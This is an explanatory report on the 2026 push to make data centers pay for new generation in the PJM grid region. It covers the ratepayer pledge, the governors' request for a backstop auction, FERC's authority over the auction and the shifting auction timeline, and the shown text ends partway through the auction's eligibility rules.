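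The governors' commitment is weak, especially in PJM. In the July version of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they promise to carry out its principles only "to the greatest extent possible" in their positions. Only four of them lead PJM states (Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia). The other nine PJM states have Democratic governors, and *Trump expands data center power price pledge* (Guillén, 2026) reports that Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them. All 13 PJM governors had signed the administration's January request to PJM, so the party split over the pledge does not mean they disagree about charging data centers. Several of PJM's largest utilities have also joined the pledge, including Dominion, Exelon and FirstEnergy, but signing it does not enable a utility to keep down its customers' share of the capacity bill.

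A promise becomes enforceable when a company puts it in a contract or a state regulator writes it into a required rate. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for the California consumer group Utility Reform Network, told the Associated Press that some technology companies that had signed the pledge were opposing a state bill that would make them keep it.

Congress has tried to turn parts of the pledge into law with a bill that would have directed states to consider standards for charging large customers for grid upgrades. States could have rejected the standards, so the bill itself would not have compelled anyone to pay. The House passed it 417–3. On September 30, it failed to advance in the Senate on a 57–43 vote, short of the 60 it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his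 party a win before the election. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted a mandatory rule.

The bill's failure may not matter much. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, said the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

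### What signatories have done since

In July, the White House published a list of results in *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026). It credited the pledge with at least $1.4 billion for Indiana customers over 15 years from a utility's arrangements with Google's parent company and Amazon. It also listed about $2 billion in benefits from Amazon's agreement in Mississippi, and a 900 MW campus in Texas that the developer Crusoe is powering with its own gas plant and batteries.

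The list is poor evidence that the pledge changed what companies do. Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry, found that all the deals with announced customer savings came before the pledge. It also counted 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed special rates for very large customers, with terms much like the pledge's. Rich Powell, who runs the Clean Energy Buyers Association, wrote that the pledge formalized a commitment already well under way, according to Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge*. The pledge may have encouraged more special rates and contracts, but many companies and utilities were already moving toward them.

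Some of the savings are also less certain than they look. DTE Energy in Michigan forecast $1.7 billion in benefits over 20 years from its contract with Google. It promised not to seek another rate increase until at least 2028 if Google and Oracle both get their data centers running. However, it had already requested a $500 million increase in 2026. Utilities nationwide had requested $18.6 billion in rate increases in 2026 by the July signing, some of it for reasons unrelated to data centers.

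In Louisiana, the dispute is over which costs belong to Meta's data center. The utility Entergy says its agreements with Meta will save other customers nearly $3 billion over 20 years. Entergy also wants to buy an aging gas plant in Texas. A consultant to the state's regulator said the plant would mainly serve Meta and raise other customers' rates. Entergy and Meta deny this and say the plant is for general growth in demand. The pledge cannot settle the dispute, because Meta could pay every cost Entergy assigns to it and other customers could still be paying for a plant they would not otherwise have needed.

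At the March signing, xAI made one of the more specific new promises. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of its parent company SpaceX, said xAI would develop 1.2 GW of power as the main supply for its supercomputer near Memphis, and would do the same for every additional data center.

None of these projects is in PJM. Parts of Michigan and Indiana are in its territory, but the utilities on the White House's list belong to the neighboring Midwest grid. Abe Silverman, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Latitude Media that no state could fully protect itself from the higher market costs that data centers cause, and that PJM and FERC would ultimately have to act.

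## What the White House and the governors asked of PJM in January 2026

On January 16, four days after Trump wrote that technology companies must pay their own way, his administration took the demand to PJM. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright presented the non-binding Statement of Principles at a White House event. In it, they and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants and to change several of its rules. Burgum and Wright lead the National Energy Dominance Council, the White House group behind the request.

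### Who signed, and when

Eight Democratic and five Republican governors signed. Maruf and Maher's *Trump and northeastern governors push for massive electricity auction* calls them northeastern, but their states extended as far west as Illinois and as far south as Tennessee. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, Wes Moore of Maryland and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed at the event, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*. Youngkin and New Jersey's Phil Murphy were about to leave office, so their successors inherited the promise.

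Accounts differ on the signing date. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* states that all 13 governors signed on January 15. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) contains the words "Today, January 15" on a page dated January 16. Some governors may have signed a day early, but the event and the public announcement were on January 16.

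PJM did not attend; a spokesman told Utility Dive that it had not been invited, and PJM told CNN that it had no advance notice of the plan. Shapiro's staff had little more notice. *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices* (Kramer, 2026) cites an aide who said the White House had proposed the meeting and the signing within the previous week. The aide also said that the auction was the White House's idea and that Shapiro had made his attendance conditional on support for a longer price cap.

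### The requests

The signers wanted PJM to hold the backstop auction by September 2026. Holt explains in *Auctioning in an Emergency* that PJM's tariff already provided for a backstop, but only after three capacity auctions in a row had missed the reserve target by at least one percentage point. Only the December 2025 auction had missed it by that much, so under that rule PJM would have had to wait at least until the 2029/2030 auction.

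They also wanted PJM to skip further consultation with its members. *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the Statement's phrase "no further CIFP processes are necessary". CIFP stands for Critical Issue Fast Path, PJM's accelerated consultation process, which it had just used to discuss large loads.

Winning plants would get 15 years of price certainty, but it is less clear which plants the signers had in mind. *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction* (Hug, 2026) says the offer is for new baseload generation, a term the Energy Department applies to coal, gas and nuclear plants. *US Data Center Demand* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), from another law firm, refers to new capacity in general, which could include batteries.

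PJM would bill load-serving entities with new data centers that had neither arranged their own new capacity nor agreed to curtailment. It would divide any remaining cost among load-serving entities according to their "remaining net short position", the gap between the capacity they need and the capacity they have secured. A utility that needs 5,000 MW and has secured 4,200 MW is 800 MW short, whether the gap comes from data centers or from the closure of an old plant. Some of the cost could therefore have reached households even if PJM had followed the Statement exactly. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), Burgum nevertheless promised to power the region "without charging its citizens a cent".

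For existing plants, the signers asked PJM to extend the price collar to the auctions for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030. The collar was then $175 to $325 per megawatt-day before adjustments. *Governor Moore Calls on PJM to Lower Energy Costs*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, describes the extension as a freeze until the end of the decade. PJM later kept the collar.

Three other requests were meant to make the forecast more reliable and get plants built sooner:

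- PJM should count a new large load only if the customer has signed an electricity service agreement, posted collateral or made a similar financial commitment.
- PJM should speed up its studies of plants already waiting for a grid connection, give priority to winners of the backstop auction, and cut study times to 150 days or less.
- PJM should start reforming the capacity market immediately, so that new rules are ready for the auction then planned for May 2027.

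### What the governors promised in return

The governors agreed to "use all available authorities" to get their state utility regulators to create rates for data centers. Under those rates, load-serving entities would pass their share of the backstop cost to new data centers that had not obtained capacity or agreed to be curtailable.

The promise mattered because PJM cannot decide which retail customers pay. Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, quoted it in a May 5 letter to the 13 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C. Mills warned that without state rules the cost might fall on other consumers, and that the uncertainty could provoke protests at FERC or discourage companies from taking part in the auction.

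### Who would bid, and who would get the bill

Many news reports described a different auction from the one in the Statement. Bloomberg News (2026) reported on January 15 that technology companies would bid on 15-year contracts for new generation. E&E News' *Trump, governors to seek power auction for data centers* and Utility Dive gave similar accounts. Maruf and Maher wrote that only technology companies with data centers could take part.

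In the auction these reports describe, a technology company decides how much power it needs, bids for it and signs a contract. The bid is evidence that the company is serious about its data center, and the company owes the money even if it later abandons the project. Kramer saw this as an advantage of the plan because it would give PJM a clearer idea of future demand.

Under the Statement, PJM would estimate how much capacity to buy, buy it, and bill load-serving entities, and states would then try to recover the money from data centers. If a data center never opened, its supplier might have no customer to charge unless the developer had already signed a contract or posted collateral. The billing arrangement itself would not make the developer pay, although the Energy Department said data centers would pay "whether they show up and use the power or not".

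Federal announcements added to the confusion. The Energy Department's press release said that PJM would allocate the costs to "data center customers" and did not mention load-serving entities. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) said that leading technology companies had "committed to funding this new generation capacity", but did not name them. Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but not until almost seven weeks later.

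Governors later asked PJM for something closer to what the press had described in January. In a letter on the Maryland Governor's Office website, they asked PJM to charge new data centers directly if possible, and otherwise to charge only load-serving entities with new data centers. They wanted an exception to the direct charge for some states, such as Virginia, if regulators there had already set a rate for large customers.

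### Where the $15 billion came from

An anonymous White House official told Bloomberg News that the auction could support about $15 billion of new plants. The next day the Energy Department put the figure at "more than $15 billion" but gave no details, according to Industrial Info Resources' *White House Meeting Calls for PJM Emergency Power Auction*. The Interior Department said the money would go to new "power-generation projects" but did not identify any.

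The investment bank Jefferies estimated that $15 billion of plants would add up to 7.5 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026). That implies a cost of $2,000 per kilowatt. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the upper end of current estimates for a gas plant, $15 billion would build 5 GW.

PJM had fallen 6,623 accredited MW short in its December auction. If new gas plants received the 79% credit that PJM gives its reference turbine, filling that gap would take about 8,400 MW of them:

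| Construction cost | Cost of filling the gap | Share that $15 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 per kilowatt | About $17 billion | About 90% |
| $3,000 per kilowatt | About $25 billion | About 60% |

The figure is therefore plausible as a rough estimate of the cost of closing most of the shortfall, though the administration did not say it had calculated the figure this way. The estimate covers the cost of building the plants. The amount customers would pay over 15 years is different, and depends on auction prices, the owners' financing costs and how much the plants earn by selling energy.

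### The PJM board's decision the same day

Hours after the White House event, PJM's board published its own plan for large loads in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (Mills, 2026). PJM had been consulting its members since August 2025, and the board did not write the plan in response to the Statement. According to PJM, the members had failed to reach consensus on any of 12 proposals. The board's plan overlapped with the Statement but left more of the details open.

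| Subject | What the governors and secretaries asked | What the board decided |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop auction | Hold it by September 2026, without more consultation | Start work immediately and consult members, with no auction date |
| Length of commitment | 15 years | Not set |
| Who gets the bill | Load-serving entities with new data centers that lack their own capacity or a curtailment agreement, then others that are short | Consider charging load-serving entities that are short because of new demand |
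| Price collar | Extend it for two auctions | Ask for comments by January 30 |
| Demand forecasts | Count only large loads with firm commitments | Require firm commitments for near-term loads, and add state review and checks for duplicate requests |
| Grid connection | Finish studies within 150 days | Create a 10-month fast track by August 2026 |
| Curtailment | A way for data centers to avoid the backstop cost | Cut new large loads without their own generation earlier in an emergency |
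| Market reform | New rules for the May 2027 auction | Complete an analysis in the first half of 2026, with no date for new rules |

The board was reluctant to become a long-term buyer of power. It wanted the backstop to be temporary while PJM looked for a lasting way to pay for new plants. It also declined to limit how many data centers could connect, which it said was partly a matter for the states.

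PJM's board encouraged data centers to bring their own new generation. A plant could use the fast track if it had more than 250 MW of accredited capacity, a state commitment to speed up permits, and a plan to start running within three years of applying. PJM would accept no more than ten applications a year. Ten plants of the minimum size would provide about 2,500 accredited MW, a little over a third of the December shortfall.

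If new demand in a supplier's area exceeded the new generation brought to serve it, the excess could be cut during an emergency. PJM would tell local utilities how much to cut, and the utilities would choose which customers. The board expected data centers to switch to backup generators for a limited number of hours a year. PJM would order these cuts before calling on customers who are paid to reduce their use, because the board did not want data centers to exhaust that program.

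The Statement would let a data center avoid the backstop cost by agreeing to curtailment, but under the board's plan, data centers without their own generation would face earlier cuts and still pay for capacity through the regular auctions. The board said supply was so tight that excluding their demand from those auctions would probably not bring the price below the maximum, and would leave existing customers paying a larger share of the bill. It left open whether to reconsider this when it designed the backstop.

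That argument depends on how much demand PJM would exclude. Holt attributes about 13,000 MW of the 2027/2028 reliability requirement to planned data centers, roughly twice that year's shortfall. Excluding all of them would have turned the shortage into a surplus and should have lowered the price. But the board's claim covered only future auctions and new loads that did not bring their own generation, so it could still be right for a smaller group of loads in a tighter market.

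### Why the governors signed

Shapiro had been fighting PJM over prices for more than a year. Pennsylvania filed a complaint against PJM at FERC in December 2024, and the settlement produced the price collar for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions. Shapiro's office says that the collar saved customers $18.2 billion and that extending it would save up to $27 billion more. Utility Dive reported a lower estimate from the market monitor, $13.1 billion for the first two auctions. Shapiro had also threatened to take Pennsylvania, a major exporter of electricity, out of PJM.

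Other governors had been organizing too. In June 2025, their staff met in Washington and proposed that states choose two members of PJM's board. All 13 states then held a conference in Philadelphia on September 22, and 11 governors agreed to form the PJM Governors Collaborative, a bipartisan forum for dealing with PJM together. *States Launch PJM Governors Collaborative*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, describes its aim as giving states and consumers more say in how PJM is run. New Jersey's published list of signatories does not include the governors of Kentucky and West Virginia, who both joined the January request.

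Elections gave them another reason to act. Electricity prices had been an issue in the 2025 races for governor in New Jersey and Virginia, and Kramer described Shapiro and Moore as possible presidential candidates. Mikie Sherrill, New Jersey's governor-elect, had campaigned on freezing rates. She called the Statement "a good first step" in *Statement by Governor-elect Mikie Sherrill on Governors’ Principles for PJM* (Sherrill, 2026).

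The signers agreed on these requests but not on what had gone wrong. Wright blamed Democratic states' climate goals and said data centers were "not the problem". The Energy Department accused PJM of forcing nearly 17 GW of plants offline, even though PJM does not own power plants. Moore wanted solar and wind alongside nuclear power, while the administration favored fossil fuels.

Governors JB Pritzker of Illinois and Phil Murphy of New Jersey supported the price cap and the charges for data centers but also wanted protection for clean energy. They worried that federal interference would hold back cheap renewable power and complained that states had too little influence at PJM.

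Mills (2026) replied to them on February 17 with his own complaints. He said the board's curtailment plan protected consumers better than a proposal from New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia. He also urged Illinois and New Jersey to delay plant closures required by their own rules, which could keep polluting plants open longer than the states intended. He encouraged both states to help developers that already had permission to connect. New Jersey had 2,639 MW of such projects, but two offshore wind projects made up almost half of that.

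### First reactions

Utility Dive reported that shares in three companies that own existing plants fell on Friday morning after the news, with Constellation down 9.7%, Talen 8.7% and Vistra 7.4%. The plan would cap what their existing plants could earn and make them compete with new plants that have guaranteed income. The power producer LS Power said an auction funded by large loads could be useful, but only without a longer price cap.

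The plan also had an unusual mix of supporters. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, backed it, as did the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted technology companies to pay their own power bills. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican former FERC commissioner, told Kramer that data centers should embrace it.

Critics mostly argued that the plan did too little about delays. Jeff Dennis of the Electricity Customer Alliance, a former Energy Department official, cited a lack of long-distance power lines and difficulty getting sites and permits. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, said the proposal did nothing to fix the wait for grid connections, according to Maize, in *Scoping out Trump’s PJM data center auction plan*. His criticism was too harsh, since the signers had asked for faster studies,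 though these would not solve problems getting transformers or local permits.

CSIS said that if the new plants opened but the expected data centers did not, the extra supply could push prices low enough to close some of the older plants that the administration wanted to keep. CSIS also expected smaller data center companies to struggle more than Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which could afford a 15-year liability or build their own plants.

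FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, attended the White House event, although her commission would have to rule on any proposal PJM filed. According to Advanced Energy United, she called the agreement "historic" at FERC's January 22 meeting. Maize reports that she also said much more work remained.

Burgum described the plan as "essentially guidance". Capstone, a research firm, told clients that the plan was a policy signal and that an auction would take at least six to 12 months to arrange. PJM missed the September deadline.

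## Who has the authority to order the auction

PJM faced no penalty for missing the September deadline because nobody with legal power over it had set that deadline. PJM is a private company that must follow its tariff and needs FERC's approval to change it. The president, the energy secretary and the governors can argue for a change, but signing the Statement of Principles did not alter any rule. PJM said only that the Statement would "inform" its own process, Utility Dive reported.

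In December 2025, before the White House raised the subject, FERC told PJM to report by January 19 on several ways to add power plants faster, including changes to its existing backstop rule, according to Certrec's *FERC Directs Nation's Largest Grid Operator to Create New Rules*. PJM had to submit the report, but FERC did not order it to hold an auction.

### Two ways to change PJM's rules

PJM usually changes its rules under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. It files a proposal and must show that the new rules would be just and reasonable and would not unduly favor some customers over others. FERC normally has 60 days to accept the proposal, reject it, or suspend it for up to five months while it investigates. If FERC does nothing, the proposal takes effect. This happened in September 2021, when the commissioners split 2–2 over a PJM rule on minimum offers in the capacity auction.

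Many designs can be just and reasonable, so FERC can't reject a filing just because it prefers another one. In January 2026, for example, it approved PJM's settings for the capacity demand curve over the market monitor's objections. The monitor estimated that the maximum price would be $526 per megawatt-day under PJM's version and $390 under its own. FERC also can't rewrite a proposal as it likes. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that FERC had gone too far when it suggested major changes to a PJM filing, even though PJM had agreed to them. PJM therefore has a lot of influence over the result because it writes the first draft.

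PJM can file most changes to its capacity market after consulting its members, even if they vote no. It has less freedom in other areas. In 2019, when PJM wanted to change how it pays for operating reserves, it acknowledged that it could not make some of the changes alone under section 205 (FERC, 2020). The utilities that own PJM's transmission lines also say that only they can propose regional transmission rates.

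Section 206 lets FERC act without waiting for PJM. FERC must first find that an existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory, and then set a replacement. In the reserves case, it took both steps and gave PJM 45 days to file the new rules. States, companies and consumer advocates can also start a section 206 case by filing a complaint, as Pennsylvania did before it won the price collar. Whoever wants the change has the burden of proof. In May 2026, FERC turned down two solar developers who wanted to leave PJM's connection process without a penalty, partly because they had not met that burden, according to the law firm blog Troutman Energy Report (2026).

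FERC could probably have used section 206 to order a backstop auction. It would have needed evidence that PJM's existing rules were unreasonable, perhaps because they made PJM wait too long before buying more capacity. But a section 206 case can take longer than the eight months in which the governors wanted an auction held. In February 2025, FERC began examining PJM's rules for data centers built beside power plants. It found the rules unjust in December and told PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. In April 2026 it rejected part of PJM's response. In June, 16 months after the case began, FERC was still ruling on objections and accepting only some of PJM's revisions, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2026).

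The choice of section can also affect what happens after an auction. In December 2022, after plant owners had submitted their offers, PJM discovered that it had overstated how much capacity the southern Delmarva Peninsula needed. FERC let PJM correct the figure under section 205, but an appeals court overturned that decision in 2024 because the correction changed the rules retroactively. In January 2026, a different appeals court held that the earlier ruling had not settled whether FERC could find the auction's outcome unreasonable under section 206 and grant relief (Troutman Energy Report, *D.C. Circuit Confirms FERC's Section 206 Authority to Reprice PJM Capacity Auctions*, 2026). Investors in a plant with a 15-year commitment may want to know how far section 206 would let FERC change the auction's outcome for them.

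### The backstop rule PJM already had

The existing backstop, which must wait for three deficient auctions in a row, has been in PJM's tariff for years. In a 2016 copy of the tariff, the capacity market's purposes include a "Reliability Backstop mechanism" to make sure the region has enough generation, transmission and demand reduction (PJM, 2016).

A shortage in one auction may shrink by itself, which is a good reason to wait before buying many years of capacity. Soon after the December 2025 auction, PJM said its next demand forecast could be significantly lower, partly because it was vetting large loads more strictly. But FERC commissioner David Rosner called the shortfall "unacceptable" and told PJM to file changes without further delay, Utility Dive reported. New plants take years to build, so waiting for two more bad auctions could leave the region short for much longer.

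PJM's board therefore told its staff in January to "accelerate and execute" a backstop purchase, according to PJM (2026). The purchase required a change to the tariff, and a new rule could also set terms such as the price, the quantity, the length of the commitments and who would pay.

The new rule has not saved much time so far. PJM has already had two deficient auctions, and if the one scheduled for December 9 is also deficient, PJM will have had three in a row before bidding opens under the new plan.

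### Where federal authority stops

States control the construction of power plants. FERC can approve a payment that makes a plant worth building, but it cannot grant a local permit or make a state accept the plant. Rosner said in January that FERC was "entirely dependent" on states, suppliers and developers to turn prices into plants. In a statement in FERC's *Docket No. ER26-455-000*, a commissioner urged states to pursue their own purchases of new power and said PJM's market was meant to support such efforts, "not supplant them".

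Two Supreme Court decisions from 2016 help show where the boundary lies. *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* was about a FERC rule that required grid operators, in most circumstances, to pay customers the same price for reducing their electricity use as they paid power plants for generating it. Plant owners argued that this amounted to regulating retail customers, which was the states' job. The court sided with FERC, 6–2, reasoning that the payments directly affected wholesale rates and that FERC had not set any retail rate. A wholesale rule could be lawful even if it had a large effect on retail prices.

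The backstop auction passes this test fairly easily. PJM would buy capacity from plant owners and charge load-serving entities, which already buy wholesale power. The cost would affect household bills, but FERC would not set them. In a 2020 dispute over PJM's treatment of state-subsidized plants, FERC similarly said it had jurisdiction over PJM's "procurement of capacity", according to JD Supra.

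The governors had asked PJM to charge data centers directly if it could, but that would be much riskier legally. Most data centers are retail customers, so a PJM charge on them could look like a retail rate. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's separate plan for large loads and objected that its curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

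The second case, *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, limits what states can do instead. To get a new gas plant built, Maryland ordered its utilities to sign a 20-year contract with a developer. If PJM's capacity price fell below the contract price, the utilities would pay the developer the difference, and if it rose above the contract price, the developer would pay them. The developer had to sell the plant's capacity in PJM's auction to be paid. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Maryland had in effect replaced a wholesale rate that FERC had approved. Lower courts had already rejected New Jersey's 15-year contracts for similar reasons.

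The backstop auction resembles Maryland's program because it would also give a new plant a steady income for many years. But PJM would put the arrangement in its tariff and FERC would approve it, so *Hughes* doesn't stop PJM from holding the auction. *Hughes* does mean that a governor frustrated with PJM could not copy the auction at home by topping up a plant's income from the capacity market. The court left states other options, including tax breaks, direct subsidies and state-owned plants, as long as they did not tie the support to taking part in the wholesale auction.

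*Hughes* also leaves states free to set the retail rates that the governors promised for data centers. But under earlier Supreme Court rulings, a state generally can't stop a utility from recovering a wholesale charge that FERC has approved, so someone in the state still has to pay it.

PJM's authority to hold the auction was therefore never its main legal problem. FERC accepted the proposal on September 29 and left only two issues for further argument, how to share the cost and how to make sure that suppliers pay.

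### What the Energy Department can do

FERC is an independent agency within the Energy Department. The energy secretary can propose a rule and set a reasonable deadline for FERC to act on it, but FERC decides whether to adopt it. Wright used this power in October 2025 to propose national rules for connecting large loads, and asked for final action by April 30, 2026.

This gives the secretary little control, as an earlier attempt shows. In 2017, during Trump's first term, Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed a rule that would have helped coal and nuclear plants cover their costs in markets such as PJM. In January 2018, all five FERC commissioners, including four Trump had appointed, voted to end the proceeding.

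The secretary has more direct power in an emergency. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order temporary connections between power systems and order plants to generate and deliver electricity. On August 21, 2026, the department used this power to keep two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania available until November 20, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Its first order to PJM and the plant's owner to keep the units available came in 2025.

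The Department of Energy can also act quickly. PJM applied for an emergency order on September 1 and received one the same day. The department directed PJM to run specified units as needed. It also let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, when operators may have to cut off customers.

These orders suit a crisis in which the equipment already exists. Using one to pay for new plants over 15 years would greatly stretch a power meant for temporary measures. But the administration interprets energy emergencies broadly. *DOE Order No. 202-26-33A* cites Trump's 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency and his plan for winning the AI race. The Department of Energy could argue that a long-term shortage justifies a wider order, but a court would probably ask how a plant that won't open for several years could relieve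 the emergency.

Even an emergency order can lead to a FERC proceeding. The 2025 Eddystone order did not specify how PJM should divide the cost of keeping the units available, so PJM filed a proposed method under its agreement with load-serving entities. According to PJM's reply (2025), environmental groups protested the filing, and a group of industrial customers filed a narrower objection. An order to build new plants would raise the same question of how to divide the cost, with far more money involved.

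The Energy Department can also file comments at FERC, as states, companies and consumer groups can. In October, it filed comments urging PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and equipment they need, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026).

### How much control the president has over FERC

The president appoints FERC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chooses the chair. To limit the president's influence over electricity rates, Congress gave commissioners staggered five-year terms, barred more than three from belonging to one party, and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

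Trump has challenged that arrangement across the government. In February 2025, he ordered independent agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House for review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. His administration argues that agencies exercising executive power must answer to an elected president. Opponents argue that Congress can protect some officials from political pressure, a position the Supreme Court accepted in a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission. Trump tested that precedent by firing a member of that commission, and the court heard the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in December 2025.

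FERC has also faced some of this pressure. Willie Phillips, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, left in April 2025 after the White House asked him to resign. Trump later chose Laura Swett and David LaCerte as commissioners and made Swett chair. Biden nominated the other three members serving in July 2026.

Even with more control over the commissioners, Trump would not fully control PJM's tariff, because FERC would still have to justify its decisions with evidence and opponents could challenge them in court. On September 29, FERC, led by Trump's chosen chair, delayed an auction that the White House had wanted that month. The delay is some evidence that the legal process still mattered, though FERC and the White House shared the aim of making data centers pay.

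### FERC's warnings to PJM

On June 18, FERC opened a section 206 case about PJM's service for large loads, including those built beside power plants. It issued a show-cause order telling PJM and the utilities that own its transmission lines to propose new rules or explain why their tariff was reasonable without them. FERC still has to prove that the tariff is unreasonable before it can impose new rules.

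PJM and the utilities asked for more time to prepare their own proposals under section 205. On August 14, FERC (2026) paused the case for 90 days and moved the deadline for responses from August 17 to November 16. Any company or utility that filed suitable changes by then would not have to answer the original order for now. PJM said it would propose faster connections, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and new transmission services for large loads that can reduce their use.

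The show-cause case is mostly about connections and transmission, so it could not directly produce the backstop auction. But in the June order, FERC also required PJM to report on its plans to find enough capacity for large loads. In that report, *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026), PJM told FERC to expect the backstop filing around July 31.

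At a conference on July 23, Swett again warned PJM's members that FERC would use "the full extent of our legal authority" if they did not agree on credible reforms by the end of September (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026, *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction*). LaCerte promised to use every legal authority FERC had, "and maybe some more". Peter Lake of the White House's National Energy Dominance Council said the administration would not tolerate continued failure.

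Swett's deadline concerned how PJM makes decisions, not the auction. FERC commissioners complained that PJM's process was too complicated and secretive, and LaCerte wanted members to state their positions on a ballot. FERC might have trouble imposing some governance changes, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that it could not use section 206 to replace the board of California's grid operator. Changes to PJM's voting rules might be easier to defend if FERC could show that they directly affected rates.

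### How the auction date moved

PJM began with a slower timetable than the White House wanted. It held seven workshops in February and March and opened a formal consultation in April, although the January signers had told it that no more consultation was needed.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Planned timing of the auction |
|---|---|---|
| January 16 | The White House and governors make their request | By September 2026 |
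| January 16 | PJM's board publishes its own plan | No date |
| April | PJM proposes a timetable | March 2027 |
| May 19 | PJM's board speeds up the plan | September 2026 |
| July 31 | PJM files the proposal at FERC | Offers from September 30 to October 21, 2026 |
| September 29 | FERC suspends the proposal for five months | On hold |
| October 29 | PJM files an amended proposal | Offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027 |

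PJM chose March 2027 because it first wanted to help data centers and developers of new plants arrange private contracts, with its consultant, Charles River Associates, acting as a confidential go-between. It would then hold the central auction. PJM (2026) argued in its April paper that allowing time for the private contracts could help the whole process succeed.

FERC commissioners sharply criticized the March 2027 date on April 16, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls, Co-Located AI Generation*. About a month later, PJM's board moved the auction up to September. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that waiting until 2027 would increase the risk to reliability because demand from large loads was growing so quickly. *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September* (Acharya, 2026) also mentions the pressure on PJM to connect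 data centers. These factors probably influenced the board, but PJM already knew in April that demand was growing quickly, so the criticism looks important.

The faster timetable left members less time to agree. Members, the market monitor and PJM itself submitted 13 proposals for the auction and 11 for managing large loads when capacity is short. The members held advisory votes on all of them on June 30. The board then set aside a proposal that would have let buyers sign up voluntarily. PJM (2026) told members on July 31 that the board saw some merit in the idea but doubted that enough buyers would sign up to fill the shortage. PJM filed its plan the same day.

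PJM had left almost no room for delay. According to its *Reliability Backstop Procurement Fact Sheet*, PJM could start taking offers on September 30 if FERC accepted the plan without changes. FERC ruled on September 29, 60 days after the filing. FERC had taken more than three months to approve PJM's fast track for connecting new plants, filed in February.

FERC's suspension delayed the auction. Swett complained of a "mess" at PJM (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). FERC opened a hearing based on written arguments and a section 206 proceeding in case the rules needed changing, but it encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a better proposal under section 205. FERC had taken the same approach in the large-load case, where it got PJM to write new rules by threatening to act itself.

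The new March date is almost the same as the one FERC's commissioners criticized in April. Political pressure persuaded PJM to move faster, but PJM still needed a proposal that FERC would approve. If PJM had taken more time to prepare the first filing, it might have avoided some of the problems. But people had been arguing since January over who should pay, and a few more months might not have settled it.

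PJM consulted its members again on October 22 and filed the amended plan a week later. If bidding opens on March 1, PJM expects to set the final amount on April 28 and publish the results on May 10, according to PJM Inside Lines.

FERC does not appear to have ruled on the amended plan as of December 5, 2026. The usual 60-day review would end on December 28, although a request for more information could extend it. If FERC rejects the amended plan, PJM could in principle return to the original when the suspension ends around the start of March. PJM would then be asking companies to bid on 15-year commitments while FERC was still deciding who had to pay for them.

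## How the auction selects and pays new power plants

When FERC suspended the backstop auction in September, it left the rules for choosing and paying suppliers mostly unchanged. According to Troutman Energy Report, its hearing instead covers how to divide the cost, what a transmission owner owes if it leaves PJM, and how much collateral the buyers must post. Developers who bid in March will probably face the design PJM's board approved on July 27, with a few later changes.

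The board set out that design in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). For example, a developer might plan a gas plant with 500 accredited MW that would open in spring 2029, and want $500 per megawatt-day for its capacity. If the plant received the same 79% credit as PJM's reference turbine, its full output would be about 633 MW, and it would cost about $1.9 billion at $3,000 per kilowatt.

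### What counts as new

The plant must add new generating capacity to the grid. The developer must obtain new rights to deliver that capacity or take over the rights of a plant whose owner had closed it or announced its closure by April 10, 2026. The plant must start running by June 1, 2032, with any grid upgrades it needs already finished.

Developers can offer to expand existing plants or bring retired ones back into service. Batteries also qualify, as do groups of customers who newly agree to cut their electricity use on request.

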